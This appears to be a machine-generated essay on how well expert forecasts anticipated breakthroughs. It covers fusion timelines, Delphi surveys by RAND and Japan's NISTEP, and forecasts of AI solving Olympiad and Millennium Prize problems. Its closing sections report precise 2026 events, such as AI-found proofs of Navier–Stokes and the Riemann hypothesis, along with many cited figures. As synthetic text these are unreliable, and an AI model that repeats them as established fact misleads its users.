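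According to Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, a Romanian summary of a 2026 *Economist* article, ITER's partners first planned to finish the machine in 2016. When Temming wrote in 2018, they planned to switch it on in 2025. They now expect first plasma, the hot electrically charged gas in which fusion happens, no earlier than 2033 and full operation in 2039. As of 2026, the expected start is therefore at least seven years away, no closer than it was in 2018.

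An engineering schedule should be easier to get right than a guess about when an unknown proof will be found, since the builders know which parts they need. Much of ITER's delay came from how the partners divided the work. Each country insisted on making critical components, and six members share the manufacture of the magnets. The estimated cost rose from $18 billion to $32.4 billion, so the delay wasn't simply the result of governments refusing to pay more.

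These delays have also pushed back forecasts of first power. Takeda and colleagues' table lists a 2012 European roadmap with a target of fusion electricity by 2050, and a 2019 paper predicting that the demonstration plant would begin operating in the 2050s. After ITER was delayed again in 2024, US senators asked fusion experts when commercial reactors would arrive and got a range of answers (McKenzie, 2024, *After Latest ITER Delay, Senators Quiz Fusion Experts over Commercial Reactor Timelines*).

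### What fusion companies expect

Private companies give earlier dates. The Fusion Industry Association, their trade body, has surveyed them every year since 2021. In the first survey, more than two-thirds expected fusion electricity to enter the grid in the 2030s, and 20 per cent expected it in the 2040s or 2050s, Physics World reported. The Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025) found that two-thirds of the 45 companies that answered expected the first plant, whoever built it, to deliver electricity between 2031 and 2040. In 2026, 71 per cent expected commercial electricity from the first plant "by the 2030s", according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026).

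Physics World took this as a sign that confidence had grown. But if all 56 companies in the 2026 survey answered the question, the difference between two-thirds and 71 per cent is about three companies. "By the 2030s" may also include firms that expect a plant before 2030, whereas "in the 2030s" would exclude them.

The sample has also changed a great deal. The association counts 23 companies in its first survey, although Physics World says 35. *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (Nuclear Industry Association, 2026) reports that six companies joined and three withdrew in the past year. The companies that left may have been less hopeful than those that joined.

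The share did not fall, which is more interesting because the middle of the 2030s was 14 years away in 2021 and is now only nine. The constant-rate model implies that if progress had stalled, companies should have moved some of their dates into the 2040s. Perhaps they have finished enough stages of their work to justify keeping their dates.

Fusion firms also have strong reasons to keep their short timelines whatever happens. A firm that expected its first plant in 2070 would struggle to find investors. Their trade body has an interest in short timelines too. In a presentation, it described its purpose as speeding up commercial fusion "through advocacy and education" (Fusion Industry Association, 2024).

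All 45 companies that answered in 2025 expected to be operating their own commercially viable pilot plants by 2040, and 40 of them expected this by 2035. The Fusion Industry Association, however, called it implausible that every company would succeed at scale. Its total for what the companies said they would need to get there was more than $77 billion, eight times what they had raised by then.

### The National Ignition Facility

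The National Ignition Facility at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory provides a better test, because its managers set a date for a result that physicists could measure. The facility fires 192 laser beams at a small container holding a pellet of fuel. Its managers planned to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. Ignition here means a gain above 1, where the fusion reaction releases more energy than the lasers deliver to the target.

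In 2005 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, judged that the first attempts at ignition, then planned for 2010, were unlikely to succeed. The laboratory missed its 2012 target by a wide margin. In 2016 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which funds the facility, concluded that it was uncertain whether the existing machine could ever reach ignition.

On 8 August 2021, a shot released about 1.3 megajoules of fusion energy from 1.9 megajoules of laser light, several times more than any earlier shot. The team could not match it in the following months, which gave the doubters some new evidence. In December 2022, a shot produced 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, a gain of about 1.5, as The Daily Upside's *Will Power-Hungry AI Be the Catalyst for a Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough?* reported. Tammy Ma, who directs the laboratory's fusion institute,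 said the facility had reached ignition at least ten times by May 2026.

JASON was right about the early attempts, and the managers' date was ten years too early. The 2016 review looks worse in hindsight, since ignition came six years later on essentially the same laser. By then the laboratory had better targets and understood better how to compress them, which the reviewers could not have counted on. Someone who predicted an earlier date after the August 2021 shot would have done well, as long as they did not return to a later one when the repeat attempts fell short.

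Ignition had surprisingly little effect on forecasts of fusion power. About two-thirds of firms expected electricity in the 2030s in both the 2021 company survey, before ignition, and the 2025 survey, after it. This may be reasonable. Ma told Gizmodo that the facility's designers built it to provide data for national security experiments, not to produce energy efficiently. Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory said that its lasers fire one to three times a day, while a power station would need about ten shots a second. The gain also excludes the electricity the lasers use. *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026), nuclear-news' extract from a *Financial Times* article, points out that no fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility consumes.

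A forecaster who had listed the stages leading to fusion power could have marked ignition as complete in December 2022 without changing the date they expected fusion to supply the grid. Only forecasters who had doubted that ignition was possible, or had expected it to take much longer, had a reason to shorten their estimates.

### Was it only money?

Many fusion researchers say that the old forecasts failed because the work lacked funding. Paz-Soldan, the director of Columbia University's fusion centre, writes in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that fusion funding was at a "sub-critical level" for much of the time. The oil crisis of the 1970s brought a surge of money, but budgets collapsed after oil prices fell in the late 1980s. Congress gave the programme 40 per cent less than the Department of Energy had requested for 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress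 and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*. An anonymous plasma physicist claims in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022) that US spending has been lower than under the 1976 plan that might never have produced a reactor.

The explanation that fusion was underfunded dates from before the predictions failed. The ERDA planners wrote in 1976 that a programme run at the lowest level of funding might never build a practical system, and none appeared.

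But fusion dates also slipped while funding was rising. In 1979, during the surge of funding that Paz-Soldan describes, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that predictions of breakeven, a gain of 1, had proved too optimistic. It added that milestone dates had slipped because managers switched to other approaches when some designs ran into trouble. The National Ignition Facility also missed its date by ten years despite having a purpose-built laser and a dedicated campaign, and ITER has slipped even as its budget has grown.

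Lack of money probably explains why nobody built the demonstration reactors in the 1976 plan. But the projects that did get large sums suggest that the reactors would have been late even with full funding, though perhaps by ten or twenty years rather than indefinitely.

The argument also assumes that a forecaster isn't responsible for predicting budgets. Carlos Romero Talamás, who founded the start-up Terra Fusion, told Gizmodo that the old optimism "implied that there would be adequate and sustained funding". Most people who heard that fusion was 20 years away will have missed that condition. A forecaster asked when fusion power will arrive should allow for the chance that governments lose interest. A pollster who wants to know how hard the remaining work is could ask for two dates, one that assumes steady funding and one that makes no assumption about it. If only the second date gets later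 from one poll to the next, respondents have become more pessimistic about political support for fusion rather than about the physics.

Private investment now provides a partial test of whether a lack of funding explains fusion's delays. The Nuclear Industry Association reported that fusion companies had raised 14.24 billion dollars by July 2026. That is about a fifth of what the planners of 1976 asked for, since their 15 billion dollars would be roughly 75 billion at today's prices, and it is split among more than fifty companies. If the companies fail to deliver in the 2030s, people could still blame funding, but with less reason than before.

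### Estimates in 2026

The shortest estimates this year come mostly from people who run fusion companies. Bob Mumgaard, chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, said in IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026) that his firm's first plant could be on the grid in the early 2030s. He warned against "the fallacy that the past is prologue" and argued that large-scale computing, AI and new materials were speeding up the work. In June his company published papers on the plant's design and said they confirmed that the plant would produce more electricity than it uses. Some researchers replied that only results from a working reactor could validate the predictions (Gibney, 2026, *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*).

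Von der Brelie (2026) reported in *Could nuclear fusion power save planet Earth* that Focused Energy, a German laser fusion firm, hopes to have its first commercial plant running in 15 years at the earliest. That would be 2041 or later, after the decade that most companies name. Romero Talamás expects that within about ten years a machine will produce more energy than all its equipment uses, with large-scale deployment to follow.

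Researchers at public institutions are more cautious, or decline to give a date. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, ruled out connecting a fusion plant to the grid in the next five to ten years, according to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă*, summarising the *Financial Times*. He has an interest too, since a private plant in the early 2030s would be running before ITER's first plasma. Ma said only that fusion was worth pursuing "whether it takes us a decade or five", and that more money would shorten the wait.

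Hardly any of these people gave a probability. One who did was the anonymous physicist of 2022, who put the chance of fusion at 80 per cent before 2035 and 90 per cent before 2040.

The first test of the companies' dates will come in 2028, when Helion Energy has promised to start supplying Microsoft with fusion electricity. *For a New Department of Energy lab to examine laser fusion* (2025) calls claims of fusion on the grid in less than a decade "outrageous". Its author has never doubted that fusion will succeed, but expects the start-ups making these claims to collapse, and asks whether Helion means to supply the contracted 50 megawatts for a microsecond. A bet on the 2028 date would need to specify how long the power has to stay on and whether the plant must produce more electricity than it uses.

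## Structured forecasts: Delphi panels and scored predictions in medicine

The fusion forecasts are hard to compare because each forecaster chose which event to predict and how to word it. In a Delphi survey, the organisers put the same questions to a panel of experts, show everyone a summary of the answers, and then ask again. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, did this for fusion power and several medical advances in 1963, and Japanese government agencies have done it for hundreds of topics about every five years since 1971. Many of the predicted dates have now passed.

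### How the rounds work

RAND researchers developed the Delphi method because they worried that in meetings the loudest person might prevail over the one with the soundest argument, and that people are reluctant to abandon an opinion in front of their peers (Gordon, 2016, *The Delphi Method*). In an earlier project, RAND had looked for the best way to combine the forecasts of horse-racing experts, which anyone could check within 24 hours, unlike long-range forecasts of technology.

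Gordon illustrates the rounds with a forecast of the date of the first crewed landing on Mars. In the first round, each expert gives a date. In the second, the organisers report the range and ask the people with the earliest and latest dates to reconsider or give their reasons. In the third, everyone sees the new median and these reasons, and can revise their date or argue against the reasons. A fourth round repeats this. The panellists never learn who gave which answer. Gordon considers anonymity and feedback the essential parts of the method. Japan's surveys keep both but use only two rounds.

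Most Delphi panels have 15 to 35 members, whom the organisers choose for their knowledge. Gordon therefore warns that a panel's answers don't predict what a larger population, or even a second panel, would say.

### The RAND forecasts of 1964

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, describe the first published Delphi study. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. Each of the six panels returned about 15 replies per round.

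The science panel first listed inventions and discoveries that its members thought were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. For each of the 49 items, the members divided their probability among several periods. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each member's probability reached 50 per cent and took the median of those years. The table shows six of the 31 items in their final chart, with the verdict Gordon gave on each decades later.

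| Development | Median date | Middle half of answers | Gordon's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | 1972–1988 | Success |
| Widely accepted drugs that change personality | 1983 | 1980–2000 | Success |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | Miss |
| Limited weather control | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Miss |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Miss |
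| Chemical control of some hereditary defects | 2000 | 1990–2010 | Success |

The panel expected fusion power in 22 years. A quarter of its members gave dates of 2000 or later, but even 2000 was at least 26 years too early.

The medical forecasts did better. Gordon also counts organ transplants, artificial organs and oral contraceptives as successes. The panel did less well on its more ambitious medical items, which included general immunisation and chemical control of ageing to extend human life by 50 years. Bauman (2020) noted in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short look back for RAND, that nobody could yet control the ageing process.

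Gordon judged whether each item happened, but not whether it happened on time. The chart orders the items by median date, which puts automated language translators between 1971 and 1975. Gordon counts them as "on target" without saying when they arrived. He also helped run the study he was judging, and he called his review cursory.

### Scoring the panel's confidence

A median date is difficult to score on its own, because a 50 per cent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Gordon and Helmer also asked three of the panels for the year by which they were 90 per cent confident of each event. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the median date. At that ratio, the science panel would have been 90 per cent sure of fusion power by about 2004 and of general immunisation by 2018.

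These dates allow little chance that a problem will turn out much harder than expected. If the chance of success is the same every year, the 90 per cent date is 3.3 times as far away as the median. On that assumption, the panel's medians would give 90 per cent dates of 2037 for fusion power and 2064 for general immunisation.

The same ratio gives a rough test of the whole list. The first 18 items had median dates up to 1994, so the panel should have been 90 per cent sure that each would happen by 2018 at the latest. If it was well calibrated, about 16 of the 18 should have come true. Gordon lists 12 of them as successes and three as misses, and doesn't mention the other three.

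If all three unmentioned items came true, the panel's average Brier score is 0.14. If none did, it is 0.28, slightly worse than answering "50 per cent" every time. A well-calibrated panel would expect 0.09. One of the three, a reform of physical theory that would clear up the confusion between quantum theory and relativity, has not happened. So the panel was probably overconfident, though 18 items are too few to say by how much.

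The panel on war prevention gave probabilities directly, with median estimates of a 10 per cent chance of another major war within ten years and a 20 to 25 per cent chance within 25 years. By "major war" Gordon and Helmer evidently meant a third world war, which did not happen, so these forecasts score 0.01 and about 0.05. As with P versus NP, one outcome can't show whether the probabilities were right.

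### Agreement without accuracy

In the four panels that answered the same questions more than once, the gap between the upper and lower quartiles typically shrank to five-eighths of its original size. The members came to agree more closely, but they could have been agreeing on a wrong date.

Gordon and Helmer asked their automation panel when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. Gordon and Helmer then explained that "understand" meant only the ability to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the range narrowed to 1984–2000. The clearer wording helped the panel agree, but no machine could do this by 2000.

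A panel's median forecast can shift a lot without a new discovery. The science panel's median for the personality drugs went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 within a few months. During that time, Gordon and Helmer had reworded the item and some of the respondents had changed, but Gordon and Helmer could only guess how much of the shift these changes caused. In the decade between Gasarch's first two polls on P versus NP, the median date moved by only 30 to 50 years.

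The war panel's estimates fell between June 1963 and January 1964, at least partly because panelists changed their minds. Among the people who answered both times, nobody raised their estimate of the ten-year probability of war, and the median reduction was a fifth, so a change in who answered can't explain the whole fall.

Experts may also agree because they all rely on the same plan. The space panel's ranges for the next 15 years were remarkably narrow, and Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the space programme's firm timetable. But the panel's forecasts for 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. Governments did not carry out these plans, so the forecasts were wrong despite the panel's agreement.

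The weapons panel dealt with this uncertainty by giving separate dates for development at the current pace and under a crash programme. Its members thought that a crash programme would at least halve the wait for more than half of the weapons. They also gave a third date that took into account whether they expected a crash programme to happen. The quartiles for this date were further apart than those for the current-pace date.

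One panellist worried that publishing a forecast could change the outcome, for instance by attracting money to a project. Gordon and Helmer answered with a mathematical argument. Let f(x) be the probability that an event happens if the organisers announce a forecast of x. As long as f changes smoothly, there must be some x for which f(x) = x, and that forecast remains correct after people have heard it. The argument proves that such a forecast exists, but a panel would have to know f to find it.

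### Japan's 70 per cent

Japan's surveys are a much larger test. The first, in 1971, had 644 topics, and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149 topics and 2,385 respondents. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run them since the fifth. Around the end of 2009, twelve groups of experts assessed the first five surveys and judged that about 70 per cent of the topics had come true fully or partly (Yokoo 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*).

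A much smaller share came true fully. The table shows how assessors rated each survey's topics about 20 years later. The figures come from *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a summary by the Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), which has carried out studies for NISTEP.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
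| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The assessors did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when something came true. According to Yokoo, the forecasts normally look 15 to 20 years ahead, so if the predicted years were good medians, at least half of the topics should have come true after about 20 years. By that standard, the experts were far too optimistic in every survey if we count only the fully realised topics, but too cautious if we also count the partly realised ones.

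The "partly realised" category was very broad, and included topics that had come true from some points of view but not from others. The respondents in 1992 expected artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process in 2017, and the assessors judged that it already partly existed in 2009. They gave the same rating to the use of knowledge about ageing in anti-ageing therapy, which the respondents had expected in 2018. Yokoo lists 13 topics that came true more than five years early, all of which the assessors had rated "partly realised".

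The fall in the fully realised share, from 28 to 10 per cent, may have causes other than worse forecasting by later experts. The organisers gradually added more topics from basic science, and the assessors of the first survey in 1989 may have applied different standards from the 2009 assessors.

未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023) found that about 70 per cent of 1,596 topics had come true fully or partly, almost the same share as in the 2009 check. Most of the topics came from the sixth and seventh surveys, but 147 were left over from the fifth because they had not come true by 2009. Their inclusion makes the newer result a little more impressive. The assessors searched press releases and news reports for evidence, surveyed experts about the doubtful cases and then held review meetings.

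Neither figure measures how likely experts are to solve a famous hard problem. Committees chose the topics for planning purposes, and many were about extending existing systems, such as networks for travel bookings or emergency medical care. Some topics were competing technologies that were unlikely to all succeed. About 30 per cent of the failed topics from the fourth and fifth surveys failed because something else had replaced them. In medicine, however, assessors blamed technical problems for more than three-quarters of the failures.

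The second round seems to have changed the predicted dates very little. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that the second round moved the date two or three years later for about a fifth of the topics and narrowed the spread of answers by about five years for roughly half. Some of the narrowing in these surveys could come from people dropping out. NISTEP's eleventh survey, in 2019, had 6,697 respondents in the first round and 5,352 in the second, 20 per cent fewer.

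### The same medical topic in five surveys

Japan's surveys often repeat a topic, so they also show how its predicted date changes from one survey to the next. The clearest medical example in Yokoo is preventing metastasis, the spread of cancer from one part of the body to another. Three of the surveys give two dates for this topic because they listed it under both medicine and life science.

| Survey | Predicted date | Years ahead |
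|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 and 2003 | 17 and 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 and 2005 | 15 and 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 and 2011 | 15 and 19 |
| 2009 | 2023 (drug developed) | 14 |
| 2009 | 2032 (in general clinical use) | 23 |

Between 1977 and 1992, the predicted date moved later by about one year for every year that passed, as the constant-rate model predicts. If the true median wait was 16 years, there was a one in four chance that the problem would remain unsolved for the 32 years from 1977 to 2009. But the forecasts show no sign that the field was getting closer to a solution, at least before 2009.

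When a topic appeared in two fields of the same survey, it got dates three or four years apart, as we would expect from Gordon's warning about second panels. A shift of that size between surveys may therefore show only that different people answered.

The 2009 survey improved the question by asking for two dates, one for the technology and one for its general use. The two forecasts were nine years apart, a gap that a single date would have hidden. The first date, 2023, has passed, but it is difficult to check whether the forecast was right, because a drug that delays the spread of one kind of cancer might satisfy a lenient assessor but not a strict one.

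Two other medical forecasts from 1992 were easier to check. Respondents expected an HIV vaccine by 2003, but the assessors found in 2009 that nobody had developed one. Respondents also expected the average five-year survival rate for all cancers to rise from 50 per cent to more than 70 per cent by 2003, which had not happened by 2009 either. They had considered both topics among the hundred most important, so lack of interest does not explain the errors.

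For the twelfth and newest survey, NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024) invited experts to give dates up to 2055 for about 836 topics. The institute published the results in March 2026. None of the long-range dates can be checked yet, but the importance ratings show how quickly opinions can follow events. In 2019, the importance index for a very light sensor that detects infections was 1.00. According to the science journalist 小岩井 (2026), it rose to 1.44 in a follow-up survey in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, placing the sensor sixth. In the twelfth survey, the top five topics were battery recycling, floods, failing river embankments, cyber security and weather prediction. Only the cyber security topic had been in the top ten in 2021. If researchers similarly came to consider a problem more urgent, that would be little evidence of how close they were to solving it.

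### Near events and distant breakthroughs

Yokoo reports that topics with early predicted dates came true more often than topics with late ones. The 1964 list shows the same pattern. Gordon counts 11 of the 13 items with the earliest dates as successes, but only 2 of the other 18.

Much of this difference may come from when people checked the forecasts. By a 2009 assessment, a topic due in 1980 has had 29 extra years to come true, while a topic due in 2009 has had none. Some of the 1964 items, such as a direct link between the human brain and a computer, were not due until 2020 or later.

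Bryce Space and Technology's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* compared forecasts of up to 10 years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. All three groups were more accurate than an uninformed guess, and no group was more accurate than another. Forecasters were as likely to predict a date that was too early as one that was too late.

The kind of event may therefore matter more than how far away it is. Gordon and Helmer wrote that their study could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs, only to narrow down the dates of developments that people could extrapolate from the present. Solar cells show the difference between a well-defined technical step and a finished product. In 1971, Japanese experts expected a material that converts more than 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity by 1984, and assessors later judged that this had been achieved. Experts expected large,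 practical amorphous silicon cells with the same efficiency by 1998, and then by 2004, but these still did not exist in 2009.

Experts can badly misdate even an imminent breakthrough, as they did with cloning. In the sixth survey, they predicted that cloning livestock from ordinary body cells would become possible in 2015. In February 1997, shortly after they answered, researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned in this way. The 1971 panel had come closer, predicting 2000 for a similar technique in laboratory animals. Yokoo points out that a median can hide a minority who see a breakthrough coming.

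Like Dolly, other advances in biology came earlier than experts expected. In the 1992 survey, experts predicted that 46 life-science topics would be realized after 2010, but assessors judged that 29 of them had been realized at least partly by the end of 2009. In energy and in space research, where experts had also put many topics far in the future, only one or two had been. Experts who considered all distant goals equally hard would have been too pessimistic about biology and too optimistic about energy.

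Bryce Space and Technology also found that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. In the 1964 study, for example, the panel's median forecast for world population in 2000 was 5.1 billion, and the middle half of its forecasts lay entirely below a simple extrapolation of past growth. The actual figure was over 6 billion. Bauman notes that the population had reached 7.8 billion by 2020, close to the 8 billion that the panel expected in 2100. Forecasters have no comparable trend to extend for progress towards an HIV vaccine.

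## Whether expert confidence rose before breakthroughs

The Japanese survey that predicted livestock cloning for 2015 gave no warning of Dolly. Surveys could still give warning if experts usually became more confident in the years before a breakthrough, which would make their confidence a leading indicator. If experts mostly change their minds afterwards, their confidence is a lagging indicator and adds little to the news of the breakthrough itself.

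### What a fair test needs

Testing whether expert confidence rose before a breakthrough requires the date of the breakthrough and at least two dated estimates from before it. It also requires comparison problems, including some where experts grew more confident but no breakthrough followed.

Suppose researchers have a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem in the next five years. If confidence rises before 60 per cent of breakthroughs, but in only 20 per cent of five-year periods without one, a rise is three times as likely when a solution is coming. Seeing a rise should then increase the estimated chance of a solution to about 14 per cent. If confidence also rises in 60 per cent of the periods without a breakthrough, a rise should not change the estimate. Someone who studies only breakthroughs can't tell which of these two cases applies.

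Here, confidence has risen if experts' predicted date for a solution moves earlier or the probability they give to a solution by a fixed year goes up. Less time remaining until the predicted date isn't enough, because that time shrinks every year even if experts never change their prediction.

Polls can also miss experts' private information. A mathematician who has seen an unpublished proof can be very confident about the date of a breakthrough, but pollsters rarely reach such people, and their employers may not let them answer candidly.

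### An Olympiad gold medal

Forecasts about AI and mathematics are the best evidence, because organisers recorded many of them as probabilities before anyone knew the outcome. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were specialists in fields such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the near-term questions were known, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

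The specialists gave an AI system an 8.6 per cent chance of winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3 per cent, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, about three years after the forecasts. Both groups therefore scored badly, with Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

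The participants overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among specialists, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

By October 2024 forecasters were much more hopeful about the Olympiad. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, 281 people had forecast when an open-source AI system would win gold, which is a harder condition. The median forecast in *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* was July 2026, and the forecasters gave a one in four chance of success by March 2025. They had good reason to be hopeful, because in July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points on that year's Olympiad problems, one short of gold.

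This looks like a real rise in confidence nine months before the event, but we can't measure its size because different people were answering a different question.

Forecasters can also do well when they predict a score that is already climbing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected forecasts of the best score at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the median forecast as 40 per cent and the actual best score as 40.7. OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best score from 2 per cent to 24, so much of the rise was visible. But on Cybench, a test of computer security skills, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

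### A Millennium Prize problem

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel, LEAP, when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Clay Institute's prize problems. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts gave median probabilities of 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50 per cent, and another quarter gave 10 per cent or less.

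The more hopeful experts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the prize problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Later reports identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said that June that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the prize problems. Hassabis had private information, but he also had a company to promote, so it was hard to know how much weight to give his claim. The panel as a whole didn't give much weight to the leaders of AI companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what those leaders were predicting.

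The question's wording makes these probabilities hard to interpret. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explained that a problem would count as solved only once the Clay Institute had accepted the solution. The Clay Institute requires a two-year wait after publication, so a solution accepted by the end of 2027 would have to have been published by the end of 2025. Mayland therefore put the chance for 2027 at 2 per cent. He gave 40 per cent for 2030, twice the panel's median, and thought the rules might explain why other forecasters' estimates were lower.

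The score therefore depends on what counts as a solution. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, about a year after the panel had answered. If that counts, the forecast of 10 per cent by 2027 gets a poor score of 0.81. Under the panel's actual rules, nothing can count by 2027, and the same forecast will score 0.01. Some of the experts who said 10 per cent had probably overlooked the two-year rule, so their good score would not show that they had forecast well.

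LEAP asked this question only once before the announcement, so its answers can't show whether confidence was rising. Metaculus has forecasts from several dates, but from very few people. Its users forecast when an AI system, working independently, would settle a prize problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. The table shows the median over time in Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024).

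| Reading | Median date | Chance before 2030 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, January 2025 | December 2033 | 39.3% | 14 |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | July 2036 | 27.8% | 16 |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | August 2035 | 26.8% | 18 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | December 2035 | 26.5% | 17 |

Confidence fell during 2025 and had not recovered by June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement. The Olympiad gold medal of July 2025 seems to have made little difference. Some of these users may not have revisited their forecasts.

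Traders also became slightly more doubtful about DeepMind's effort. In December 2025, traders in *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, a play-money prediction market, gave the company's team a 22 per cent chance of publishing a solution by the end of 2026. By March 2026, the chance had fallen to 13 per cent. If the monthly chance had stayed constant, the passing of three months would have lowered it only to about 17 per cent.

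The experts on the LEAP panel had, however, grown more confident about AI in general. In April and May 2026, for the second time in nine months, they answered a question about the technology's long-term importance. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that they now gave more weight to the highest levels of impact. They gave AI a 24 per cent chance of having an impact comparable to agriculture's by 2040, and an 11 per cent chance of having an even greater one. A reader of that survey might have expected large advances, but could not have guessed from it that one would concern fluids.

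### A rumour and a proof

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's AI system proved that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

Inside OpenAI, confidence rose about a week before the announcement. On 1 September, researchers there heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They had been training a much stronger model since 28 August, so they decided to try it on all the open ones. They assigned some groups of AI agents to prove smoothness and others to disprove it. They also gave the agents some easier problems, including a similar question about fluids without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. Nearly 100 agents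 solved that question in about 50 hours.

The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the effort began, and another model spent 17 hours putting it into Lean.

The rumour was wrong. It came from work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved only a version of the problem without viscosity. A member of RAND's 1963 panels had worried that publishing a forecast might change the outcome, and the rumour had a similar effect. It helped persuade the researchers at OpenAI, who believed it, to use enough computing power to solve Navier–Stokes.

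Hassabis picked the right problem and was only a few months too early, but the breakthrough came from a different company. Anyone who had treated his January 2025 statement as a sign that a breakthrough was near would have forecast better than the Metaculus median. However, companies often announce that breakthroughs are imminent, and we remember this announcement because a breakthrough followed.

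Reports at the time differed on whether the problem was solved. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) appeared on the day of the announcement, but the subheading of International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* still described the proof as not independently verified. Scientific American reported that the problem was solved as the Clay Institute had written it, but that many experts think of the problem as having no outside force. Nobody knew whether the method could work without one. The method relies on ideas that Buckmaster credited to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, so specialists who followed their work had a public sign of progress.

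On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The Clay Institute can't accept any of these solutions before late 2028.

Opinion about neighbouring fields was slow to change even after OpenAI's announcement. A post the next day on Computational Complexity (2026) discussed the de Bruijn factor, the length of a computer-checkable proof divided by the length of the human one. The blogger suspected this ratio was very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why so few theorems from that field existed in Lean. Four weeks later, OpenAI released its Lean proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

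### The Riemann hypothesis

On Metaculus, the expected wait for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis fell from 34 years to about nine in the year before the proof. In November 2025, 21 forecasters had a median date of December 2059, as listed beside the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). By July 2026 the site's projection was in the 2040s, and just before Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November it was 2035, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

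The breakthrough came within days. Some users had not updated their forecasts, so the group probably expected the breakthrough somewhat sooner than 2035, but thezvi thought their real estimate was nowhere near 2026. Confidence had risen beforehand, but not enough to prepare anyone who relied on it.

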